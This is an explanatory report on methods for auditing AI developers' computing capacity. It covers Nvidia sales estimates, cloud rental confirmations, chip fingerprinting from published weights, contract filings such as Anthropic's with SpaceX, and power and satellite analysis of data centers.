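Export licenses give the US government a record of some chip sales abroad. Nvidia may sell its older H200 and H20 chips to China, with the government taking 25% of the proceeds, but it may not sell Blackwell chips there (Mahadik, 2026, *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*). American developers need no license to buy chips at home, so these records don't cover their domestic purchases. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also points out that the rule on sales to China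 gives no method for judging whether a sale takes chips away from US customers.

The chip registry that the institute recommended would fill much of this gap, but in August 2026 it was still a proposal. Congress has concentrated on exports. In July, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* reported that three export-control bills aimed at China were set to be included in the Senate's annual defense bill. Without a registry, an auditor has to collect the evidence from each seller separately.

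### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

Outsiders who cannot see sales records have to estimate chip sales from published revenue. Epoch AI estimates how much of Nvidia's computing revenue came from each chip model, then divides that amount by a range of prices. For example, $10 billion of H100 sales in 2024, at $25,000 to $32,000 each, would mean between 313,000 and 400,000 chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, provided a rare chance to test this method when he disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100) and 6 million Blackwells by October 2025, excluding China. He counted each Blackwell as two because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Epoch AI's model's estimates were 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The total is only 2% too low because the overestimate of Hoppers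 partly offsets the underestimate of Blackwells. Counting each Blackwell as 2.53 H100 equivalents, the model's estimate of total computing capacity is about 7% below the one that Huang's figures imply.

The next task is to assign these chips to owners. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. The term "large cloud service providers" appears to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, while "hyperscalers" also includes Meta. Epoch AI estimates that Meta accounted for about 13% of that revenue in 2025, so confusing the two terms would cause a large error.

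Epoch AI divides the half among companies by starting with the estimates of financial and industry analysts and adjusting them to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. This raised Meta's share from 11% to 13%, because at 11% Nvidia purchases would have become a smaller part of its spending during a year of heavy investment in AI. Microsoft gets 21%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7–8%. The model also raises these companies' chip counts by 3–6% because they pay less per chip than smaller buyers. The analysts may have seen the same company statements and talked to the same suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

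Price checks can expose errors in reported chip purchases. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for a data center in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI calculated that the chips and networking would cost about $20 billion, at less than $50,000 per chip. The $40 billion may have included other equipment or a later expansion.

About a quarter of the computing capacity Nvidia has sold is in a group that Epoch AI labels "Other", which includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects and businesses that buy their own chips. This group is a serious weakness when checking developers. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the group holds over 3 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations within weeks, would be only 3% of the group's total.

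The ownership estimates originally left out chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI now estimates these separately at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e for 2024 and 2025, compared with about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips that Chinese customers have bought officially since 2022. It assumes that none of the smuggled chips came from sales that Nvidia attributed to its largest customers. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, Epoch AI also found trade statistics consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025.

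There is also a delay between Nvidia booking a sale and anybody using the chip, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts at half a quarter to two quarters. The delay matters more when fleets grow quickly. If a company's purchases grow 3.3-fold a year, its working chips amount to about 86% of everything delivered when the delay is half a quarter, but only 55% when it is two quarters. An auditor who assumed the shorter delay when the longer one was correct would overestimate the number of working chips by more than half. An auditor with access to the company could remove most of this error by getting the actual delivery and installation dates.

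Most of the 90% intervals for chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch AI rates its Nvidia figures as the most reliable and its Trainium figures as the least. By the rule in the previous section, a check with such an interval would catch underreporting 95% of the time only if the true figure were at least about twice the reported one. Estimating each owner's share of the chips adds uncertainty. Comparisons between owners can be more reliable than the separate estimates, since an error in Nvidia's total sales moves every customer's figure in the same direction.

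### Owners and tenants

All these estimates count chips by owner, but many of the companies that train the largest models rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates what OpenAI uses (1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025), but the calculation starts from power figures that OpenAI disclosed, so it is not an independent check on those figures.

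Nvidia's annual report mentions one "AI research and deployment company" whose purchases of cloud services from Nvidia's customers contributed a meaningful amount to Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. The report gives no figure, so it confirms only that the purchases were large.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely. To identify who is renting the chips, an auditor needs rental contracts and confirmations from the cloud provider.

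Purchase records set an upper limit on the capacity a company owns. If Meta claimed more H100e than it had bought, it would need to explain the difference, and rented chips could be an honest explanation. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, and xAI trained Grok 2 on Oracle's chips. An upper limit on the capacity a company can use must therefore include chips it rents from others and exclude chips it rents out. Google's fleet, for example, serves Google DeepMind, Google's other products and outside customers, including Anthropic, and a count of the whole fleet does not show how much each gets.

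The buyer named on an invoice may also not be the company that controls the chips. Outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2 data center, for example. A developer could put chips into a joint venture and truthfully report that it owns fewer. The auditor should therefore ask which chips the developer controls, regardless of who owns them.

The ceiling is better for detecting overstatement than understatement. It can expose a company that claims more chips than suppliers sold it, but a developer that understates its research compute can explain why its figure is far below the ceiling by saying that customers use the rest.

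### Chip types inferred from published model weights

A November 2026 study showed that researchers can learn something about the hardware behind a model from its weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output), without purchase records. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined openly published models and reported in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* that six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips.

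The method relies on how training software fills a new model with starting values. An algorithm generates random-looking numbers from a single number, the seed, and the software divides this work among threads. The number of threads depends on how many cores the chip has. Kasanmascheff gives a simplified example in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. With 48 threads, one thread puts its numbers in positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 threads it puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. Hopper chips have 132 cores, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152, so each group leaves a different arrangement of numbers.

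Training overwrites most of these values, but some survive, for instance in the rows for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement for ones that reproduced the surviving values. With so many attempts, chance alone should produce a match about 8 standard deviations above normal variation. The strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

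He also tested the method on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, and an older H100 reproduced the surviving values of DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip reproduced the other model's rows. The method also agreed with the developers for all 24 models whose hardware they had named. If those models are representative, the method's error rate is below about 12% with 95% confidence.

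DePue also estimated the number of chips from each model's size and training data, assuming that the chips ran at 35% of peak speed and that training took two to three months (less for V4-Flash).

| Model | Matching chips | Estimated number of chips | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 |
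| Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 |
| MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 |

The sixth model, Kimi K3.1-Pro, starts from the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be a later version of it. The chip counts are much weaker evidence than the chip types. The highest estimate for V4-Flash is 18 times the lowest, and The Vanguard (2026) reports that the researchers are not confident in these estimates. The same arithmetic gave 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, a range that includes the 2,048 chips DeepSeek had disclosed, but one match with a known figure is weak evidence that the method is accurate.

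DePue also cautions that the pattern identifies the chip that created the starting values, which "supports, without proving" the inference that Blackwell chips also did the training. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, though he ruled them out for V4-Flash and considers them very unlikely for the other five. The study does not establish where the chips were, how the companies gained access to them or whether anyone broke export rules. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Chinese companies can rent Blackwells in countries such as Malaysia, which imported an estimated 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

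An auditor could use the method to test a developer's statement about which chips it used, though developers often make no such statement. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no recoverable sign of the hardware for over 40% of the models it examined. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that outsiders need published weights to apply the method, so they cannot use it on the closed models of OpenAI or Anthropic, but an auditor with access to those models' weights could.

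The test may also stop working on developers that know about it. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a US official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the American chips it had used. A developer could probably defeat the test by generating the starting values on an older chip and copying them to the newer ones before training begins.

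## Confirmations from cloud providers and other contract partners

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company that owns them holds the delivery records, usage logs and invoices. An auditor can draw on these records through an external confirmation, a reply that an outside party sends directly to the auditor about a fact in the audited company's books. Auditors routinely confirm bank balances and customers' debts this way. No standard form exists for confirming compute, so the request drafted below is a proposal.

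### How a confirmation works

The international rules on confirmations are in ISA 505, and the American ones are in AS 2310, which the PCAOB rewrote in 2023. Under both, the auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request and receives the reply. The company authorizes the other party to answer but does not handle the correspondence.

A positive request asks the recipient to reply either way, while a negative request asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. Silence after a negative request is weak evidence because the recipient may never have opened the letter, and AS 2310 does not let auditors rely on negative requests alone. A positive request can state the company's figure or leave a blank for the recipient to fill in. People sometimes sign a stated figure without checking it. Blank forms get fewer replies, but the numbers in them do not come from the company. A blank form suits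 compute because the auditor has few large providers to chase for replies, and having a provider sign the developer's own number would be close to checking that number against itself.

If nobody answers a positive request, the auditor follows up and then turns to other tests, such as reading invoices, delivery records and later payments. A company may also refuse to let the auditor write to a supplier, and an AI developer could plausibly cite trade secrets or a confidentiality clause in its cloud contract. Under ISA 505, the auditor has to ask for the reason and look for evidence that it is valid. If the refusal seems unreasonable, the auditor reports it to the company's board and considers how it affects the audit opinion.

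### Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003 after Bank of America announced that an account supposedly holding about €3.95 billion for a Parmalat subsidiary in the Cayman Islands did not exist. The subsidiary's auditors had a letter on the bank's letterhead confirming the balance, but people at Parmalat had forged it. The auditors had reportedly let their request go out through Parmalat's own mail, which gave the forgers a chance to intercept it and write the reply.

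Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020, when €1.9 billion that it claimed to keep in trust accounts at two Philippine banks turned out to be missing. Both banks said that Wirecard was not their client and that the account documents were false. Before that, the money had supposedly been at a bank in Singapore. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard's auditor, EY, had for several years relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the Singapore bank directly.

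At Parmalat, the company controlled the delivery of the auditor's confirmation request, and at Wirecard, a middleman supplied the evidence. Both could happen when an auditor checks a developer's compute. A developer might refer the auditor to a helpful account manager at the cloud provider, whose pay may depend on the developer's business, so the auditor should find the address of the provider's finance department independently. If the developer rents through a reseller or a joint venture, the auditor should also write to the company that operates the data center.

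### A draft request to a cloud provider

The request below uses accelerator-hours, where one accelerator-hour is one AI chip available for one hour.

| The provider fills in | What the answer tests |
| --- | --- |
| All accounts, subsidiaries and resellers through which the developer used its chips | Compute rented under another name |
| Number of chips on the reporting date, by model | Total capacity in H100e |
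| Dates of delivery and withdrawal for each batch | Whether the developer reported a year-end figure or an average |
| Accelerator-hours available and accelerator-hours used, by model | Idle capacity, and the most operations the chips could have performed |
| Amounts billed, with credits, prepayments and minimum charges shown separately | Reported spending |
| All agreements and amendments in force, with capacity not yet delivered | Promised chips that the developer counts as working ones |
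| Chips on which the provider itself serves the developer's models | Whether both companies, or neither, count this capacity |

Suppose a developer rents all its chips from one provider. For the three months to 30 September, the provider replies that 40,000 H100s were available throughout and that it delivered 20,000 GB200s on 16 August, halfway through the quarter. At 2.53 H100 equivalents (H100e) for each GB200, the developer had 90,600 H100e on 30 September but only 65,300 on average over the quarter. If it reported 65,000 H100e as its capacity on 30 September, it understated the figure by 28%, perhaps only because its finance department used the quarterly average.

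The auditor can also check the provider's answers against one another. At contract rates of $2 an hour for an H100 and $5 for a GB200, the available hours should cost $287 million. If the provider billed $330 million, the auditor would ask what the other $43 million paid for, which could be storage or chips missing from the reply.

The available hours come to 144 million H100e-hours. In that time the chips could have performed about 10^27 8-bit operations at peak speed, or about 3 × 10^26 at 30% of peak. The second figure is an upper limit on what the developer could have trained with that provider. It is three times the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, so the auditor can't tell from it whether a developer that claimed a largest run of 0.9 × 10^26 is telling the truth. To find out, the auditor needs to know how the developer used the hours.

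### What the provider cannot see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that cloud providers have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. It concludes that providers could probably develop ways to tell large-scale training from inference (running a trained model to get answers) and to measure how much compute a job used, without reading the customer's code. Providers cannot currently check what data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety evaluation, unless they have direct access to its code and data. The paper suggests that "confidential computing" services might eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

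These abilities would help a provider estimate the size of a training run more than identify its purpose. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces large numbers of answers and the training process adjusts it toward the better ones. Much of that work is inference. A provider that saw chips running a model could not easily tell whether the answers went to paying customers, the developer's own staff or the next round of training. Outgoing network traffic might give a hint, but the provider has no direct record of how much compute goes to research.

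A developer can also train a model on one cloud and fine-tune it on another, so that neither provider sees a job above the legal threshold even if the two jobs together exceed it. The auditor therefore has to add up the compute reported in all the providers' replies. Heim and colleagues also list evasion as an unsolved problem, since a customer that knows how a provider classifies jobs can try to disguise its own.

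Their proposal built on a 2023 US executive order that would have had cloud companies report when foreign customers trained highly capable models. Those reporting duties did not apply to American customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A provider would therefore answer an auditor with the developer's permission rather than under a legal duty to report.

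### One contract in two companies' filings

Public filings occasionally show both sides of a compute contract. SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, rents capacity in its Colossus data centers to Anthropic. According to the passage of SpaceX's May 2026 share-sale filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. In its own filing in October, Anthropic put the figure at about $3.1 billion a month. An auditor who found such a gap between a company's books and a supplier's reply would have to investigate.

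| Date in 2026 | Document | Monthly fee | Total | Earliest notice to cancel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 May | SpaceX's first public filing | $1.25 billion | Nearly $45 billion | 90 days' notice, no initial period mentioned |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion | $43.75–46.25 billion | 90 days' notice after three months |
| Late September (press report) | Draft of Anthropic's filing | Not reported | Up to $84.5 billion | 90 days' notice |
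| 26 October | Anthropic's public filing | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice after January and March 2027 |

The May total comes from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The September total comes from a Reuters report on the draft, which the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) relayed in *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The June and October terms come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026), a comparison by the financial research newsletter Cape Fear Advisors.

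Both figures can be correct, because SpaceX described the deal as it stood in the spring and Anthropic described the larger deal it had since become. Anthropic disclosed that it had "entered into and amended several agreements" with SpaceX between May and October, and the rising totals fit this explanation. Without a chip count from Anthropic, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the increase is for more chips and how much reflects higher prices.

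SpaceX received neither monthly amount over the summer. It reported that a "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month. That is a little over half of the full rate, as one would expect if SpaceX was still adding capacity for Anthropic, which expects to have all of it by December. SpaceX did not name the customer. Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic on 29 October, citing a person familiar with the matter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

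*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November, the company received $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter. The two amounts agree to within about 1%, which suggests that they may describe the same purchases, but neither filing connects them. Anthropic did not name its short-term providers, and some of the $5.0 billion may have come from companies other than SpaceX. With a confirmation, the auditor would ask SpaceX what it had billed Anthropic.

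The public cannot settle the matter by reading the contract either. In May, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements. SpaceX answered that they were ordinary business and that it did not depend on them, because they included a right to leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the October terms delay the earliest possible notice to January 2027.

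The episode supports two choices in the wording of the draft request. The auditor should ask about agreements "and amendments" in force on a stated date, because a reply from June would have been badly out of date by October. The auditor should also ask separately about delivered and promised capacity, because the contract rate overstated the customer's use by a factor of almost two.

### Finding all the providers

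A confirmation tests only the provider that the auditor thinks to ask. Anthropic's filing is unusually helpful because it names many of the company's suppliers. The amounts below combine Tom's Hardware's summary of the October filing with later figures from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*.

| Partner | Chips | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom | TPUs, on lease | $161.2 billion | Only if Broadcom defaults |
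| Google | TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | Trainium among others | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $47.2 billion | For breach or undelivered batches |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as missed deliveries |
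| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda lacks a facility |
| AMD | AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion, no fixed sum | Only if AMD breaches the contract |

Anthropic put its total commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The seven contracts with fixed amounts or limits add up to $646 billion. If the total counts each of them at its stated amount or limit, other contracts account for about $255 billion. The total also excludes arrangements without fixed sums, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts at another $150 billion to $175 billion. An auditor who requested confirmations only from the best-known suppliers would therefore miss a large part of the commitments.

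An auditor checking for understated compute cannot rely only on the developer's list of providers, because a developer that wanted to hide compute would leave the provider off. Financial auditors face the same problem when they look for unpaid bills to suppliers that a company has not mentioned. They write to suppliers with small or zero balances and read through later payments for names they do not recognize. For compute, the auditor could get statements directly from the developer's banks, look for payments to data center companies, and send confirmation requests to large cloud companies that the developer says it does not use.

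Other companies' filings can add names to a developer's list of providers. Before Anthropic published anything, Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that mentioned it between 1 January and 17 July 2026. Most came from investment funds, but in one, the data center company TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. The largest suppliers were the least informative. Google included its contract in a general backlog of cloud orders, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of financing for Anthropic's chips while identifying the beneficiary only as "a customer". CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic in a press release but did not mention it in its 2026 SEC filings. A search of public documents can therefore show that a provider is missing from the list, but not that the list is complete.

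### Estimating compute from spending

Sometimes a provider will confirm what it billed but not how many chips it supplied, and outsiders usually see only the money. They can convert spending into capacity with three numbers:

H100e = annual spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours in a year)

The run rate is what the developer would spend in a year if it kept spending at the pace of a given moment. When spending grows fast, the run rate differs greatly from the year's total. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew smoothly at about 2.4-fold a year, the run rate was roughly $24.4 billion by the end of December 2025.

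A price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, chosen here to reproduce Epoch AI's estimate under smooth growth, comes to about $14,900 a year for each H100e. At that price, $24.4 billion a year pays for 1.64 million H100e, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.14 million to 2.41 million. Epoch AI's own inputs may differ. Its estimate is close to a separate one based on OpenAI's disclosed power capacity. Dividing the year's $16.3 billion by the same price gives 1.09 million, which is closer to an average for the year than to year-end capacity.

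The run rate depends on how spending changed within the year. Epoch AI's estimates for Anthropic at the end of 2024 ranged from $2.5 billion to $5 billion a year, depending on the growth curve used. It settled on about $3.6 billion, or 209,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour. Monthly invoices from the providers would remove most of this uncertainty, because the auditor could read the December bill instead of estimating it from two annual totals. The invoices would also replace press reports, which may come from the developer itself.

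Price is harder to convert into compute. In its June prospectus, SpaceX offered Anthropic about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, or about $5.27 per GPU-hour. That is $5.27 per H100e-hour if every GPU is an H100, but $2.08 if every one is a Blackwell, which counts as 2.53 H100e. The same bill could therefore cover capacities that differ by a factor of 2.5, so the draft request asks for chip models.

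The price also varies with contract length. Anthropic disclosed that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year terms. Its compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.86 billion, of which $5.0 billion was for short-term compute. If, purely for illustration, long-term capacity cost $1.50 per H100e-hour and short-term capacity cost $3, the quarter's spending would have paid for an average of about 2.2 million H100e. An analyst who applied the long-term price to the whole bill would get 3.0 million, about a third too many.

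### When the bill and the compute come apart

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors. Its share sale included a $26 billion private placement with partners such as Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and agreed to a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. In arrangements like these, the invoice price may reflect only part of what the two companies exchanged. If a supplier gave a 20% discount in return for cheap shares, a calculation at market prices would understate the developer's compute by 20%. Free credits would not appear in the spending, so the provider is asked to list them.

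A cloud provider that has invested in a developer is also less impartial. Amazon reported a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mostly from its Anthropic shares, so it benefits when Anthropic looks large. Both confirmation standards require the auditor to consider whether the relationship between the two parties makes a reply less reliable. But the cloud provider records the developer's bill as revenue, so a false reply about the bill would have to agree with accounts that the provider's own auditors check. Invented invoices are therefore less likely than generous wording about capacity, and the amounts billed deserve more trust than the chip counts.

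Spending also continues when chips sit idle. Anthropic owes minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* relays a Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier $518 billion spending plan was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. If demand fell, Anthropic might use the chips less while its bill hardly changed. Anthropic recognizes the expense as compute becomes available to it, so the expense follows delivered capacity better than the commitments do, but an auditor still needs the hours used to find out how much of that capacity Anthropic used.

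Two developers with identical operations could report different compute totals without either making an error, depending on whether they count the chips that cloud partners use to serve their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services. Anthropic pays for that compute and records all the revenue, so its spending includes the chips, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 10% of its 2025 compute. Before 2026, by contrast, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from models that Microsoft hosted and did not pay for the chips, which may have amounted to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Whether or not the auditor includes these chips in the total, they belong on a separate line because the developer usually cannot move them to research.

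Payments to a provider can include much besides compute. OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified, show total costs of $34 billion, with close to half going to Microsoft. Epoch AI uses a similar figure, $16.3 billion, for all of OpenAI's cloud compute, but OpenAI also rented from Oracle and CoreWeave. Some of the money that went to Microsoft must therefore have paid for other things, presumably including Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. An auditor who treated all of it as payment for compute would overestimate OpenAI's capacity.

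The method largely fails for Google and Meta, which own most of the chips they use and so have no cloud invoices for them. Google's costs are also lower than a cloud customer's, because it designs its own chips and pays no other cloud company a profit margin. Epoch AI suggests a price below $1 per H100e-hour. If so, dividing Google's spending by $2 would give less than half of its real capacity. Epoch AI estimates Google's working fleet, about 3.4 million H100e at the end of 2025, and assigns 46% of it to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. This gives 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.01 million to 2.55 million. Part of the split rests on a statement by Google's finance chief that about half of its machine learning compute served its cloud business, so the estimate can't be used to check that statement. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that the AI laboratory's share is between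 33% and 80%, and calls this assumption "pretty rough".

Contract partners' records can still be used to check the rented part of these fleets. Meta signed a $14.2 billion deal with CoreWeave that runs through 2031, worth about $2.3 billion a year. Using CoreWeave's accounts for early 2026 and no information from Meta, Epoch AI worked out that Meta could not yet have been spending more than about $800 million a year there. CoreWeave had reported that only two customers each supplied more than 10% of its revenue, and they were almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI.

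An auditor could similarly ask Google's large cloud customers, such as Anthropic, how many chips they rented, and subtract the total from an estimate of Google's chip fleet based on suppliers' deliveries. The remainder would be the most that Google could have used itself. No outside party could confirm how Google divided that remainder between DeepMind and products such as search and advertising.

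## Electricity use and satellite images of data centers

Every chip needs electricity, and nearly all of that electricity turns into heat that the data center has to remove. Utilities meter the electricity, and satellites photograph the cooling equipment. An auditor can use either record to estimate a developer's computing capacity without relying on the developer's own figures, even when no outside party can confirm how many chips it runs.

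### From power to compute

An analyst converts a site's power into H100e with three formulas:

IT power = facility power ÷ peak PUE

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × IT overhead)

H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

Peak PUE is the ratio of a site's maximum total power capacity to its maximum IT power capacity. Companies usually publish an annual average based on energy use, which tends to be lower because cooling systems work less in winter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09. Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the processors, memory and networking in its server. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers.

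Stargate Abilene is a campus of eight buildings in Texas, built by the infrastructure company Crusoe. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The table shows a worked example for one building.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facility power | Epoch AI's estimate | 147 MW |
| IT power | 147 MW ÷ 1.4 | 105 MW |
| Power per GB200 | 1,833 W × 1.14 | 2,090 W |
| Chips | 105 MW ÷ 2,090 W | About 50,200 |
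| H100e | 50,200 × 2.53 | About 127,000 |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists almost the same values for the first building, 103 MW of IT power and 127,000 H100e. The eight buildings together have 824 MW and about 1.02 million H100e.

A mistake at any step carries through to the final estimate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes the finished campus as 1.2 GW, which is its facility power. A reader who took that for IT power would calculate 1.45 million H100e, over 40% too many. Misreading chip names can cause a larger error. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 processors, but according to Epoch AI, industry sources that report 50,000 GB200 chips usually mean 50,000 processors. Anyone who took them for superchips would double their estimate of the site's compute.

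The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that each of three buildings on Google's Nebraska campus has 79 MW of IT power. The building that opened in April 2024 holds about 40,000 H100e, and the one that opened in June 2026 holds about 111,000, because Google's newer TPUs perform more operations per watt. An estimate of compute based only on power could therefore be off by almost a factor of three if the chip generation is unknown.

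When nobody has disclosed the chips at a site, Epoch AI infers them from its estimates of who owns which chips, assuming that chips start running a quarter after they are sold. But it estimates xAI's ownership from the data centers, so it leaves those estimates out to avoid circular reasoning. An auditor who has already used purchase records faces the same problem, because the H100e figure partly repeats those records. The estimate of a site's power is still new evidence.

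### How Epoch AI reads power from images

Epoch AI finds data center sites through news reports, permits and company announcements, then buys satellite images of them. From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse, except that it usually has cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

The analysts identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans. They have fitted regressions to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predict a unit's cooling capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit occupies. They then calculate:

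IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power.

Permits provide a second estimate of a data center's power capacity. US data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Gas turbines need permits too. Operators often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, but Epoch AI warns that the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less, so an auditor who relied on generators could underestimate their capacity. Permit documents may also include blueprints, but plans can change after a company files them.

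Companies also publish figures about their data centers. Crusoe reported the power and number of chips at the Abilene data center, and Elon Musk has posted about xAI's data centers. An auditor can test a developer's report against a supplier's figure, but not against the developer's own announcement.

Images taken over several months show when a building was ready. Epoch AI judged that Abilene's first building was complete in September 2025 partly because the cars outside were neatly parked, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. The timing matters when capacity grows quickly. Epoch AI's current total for Abilene includes 206 MW in two buildings that it assumes opened around 1 November 2026, because in March one of them looked as an earlier building had seven months before it opened. Oracle had given no opening date for either building.

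Images can also contradict a company's account of its progress. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". It had promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and the April announcement moved the first phase to December 2026.

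Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when xAI had permits for 15. After local residents complained, the company began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity for two sites, and its estimates for both were nearly exact. When it could compare its results only with another estimate, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of that estimate. It judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If so, a site's reported power would have to be wrong by nearly a factor of two for a comparison with these estimates to catch the error reliably.

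These results probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch AI adjusted its cooling model after seeing the reference data, and the largest error was bigger before the adjustment. Manufacturers' specifications also suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch AI has not seen an error that large in practice.

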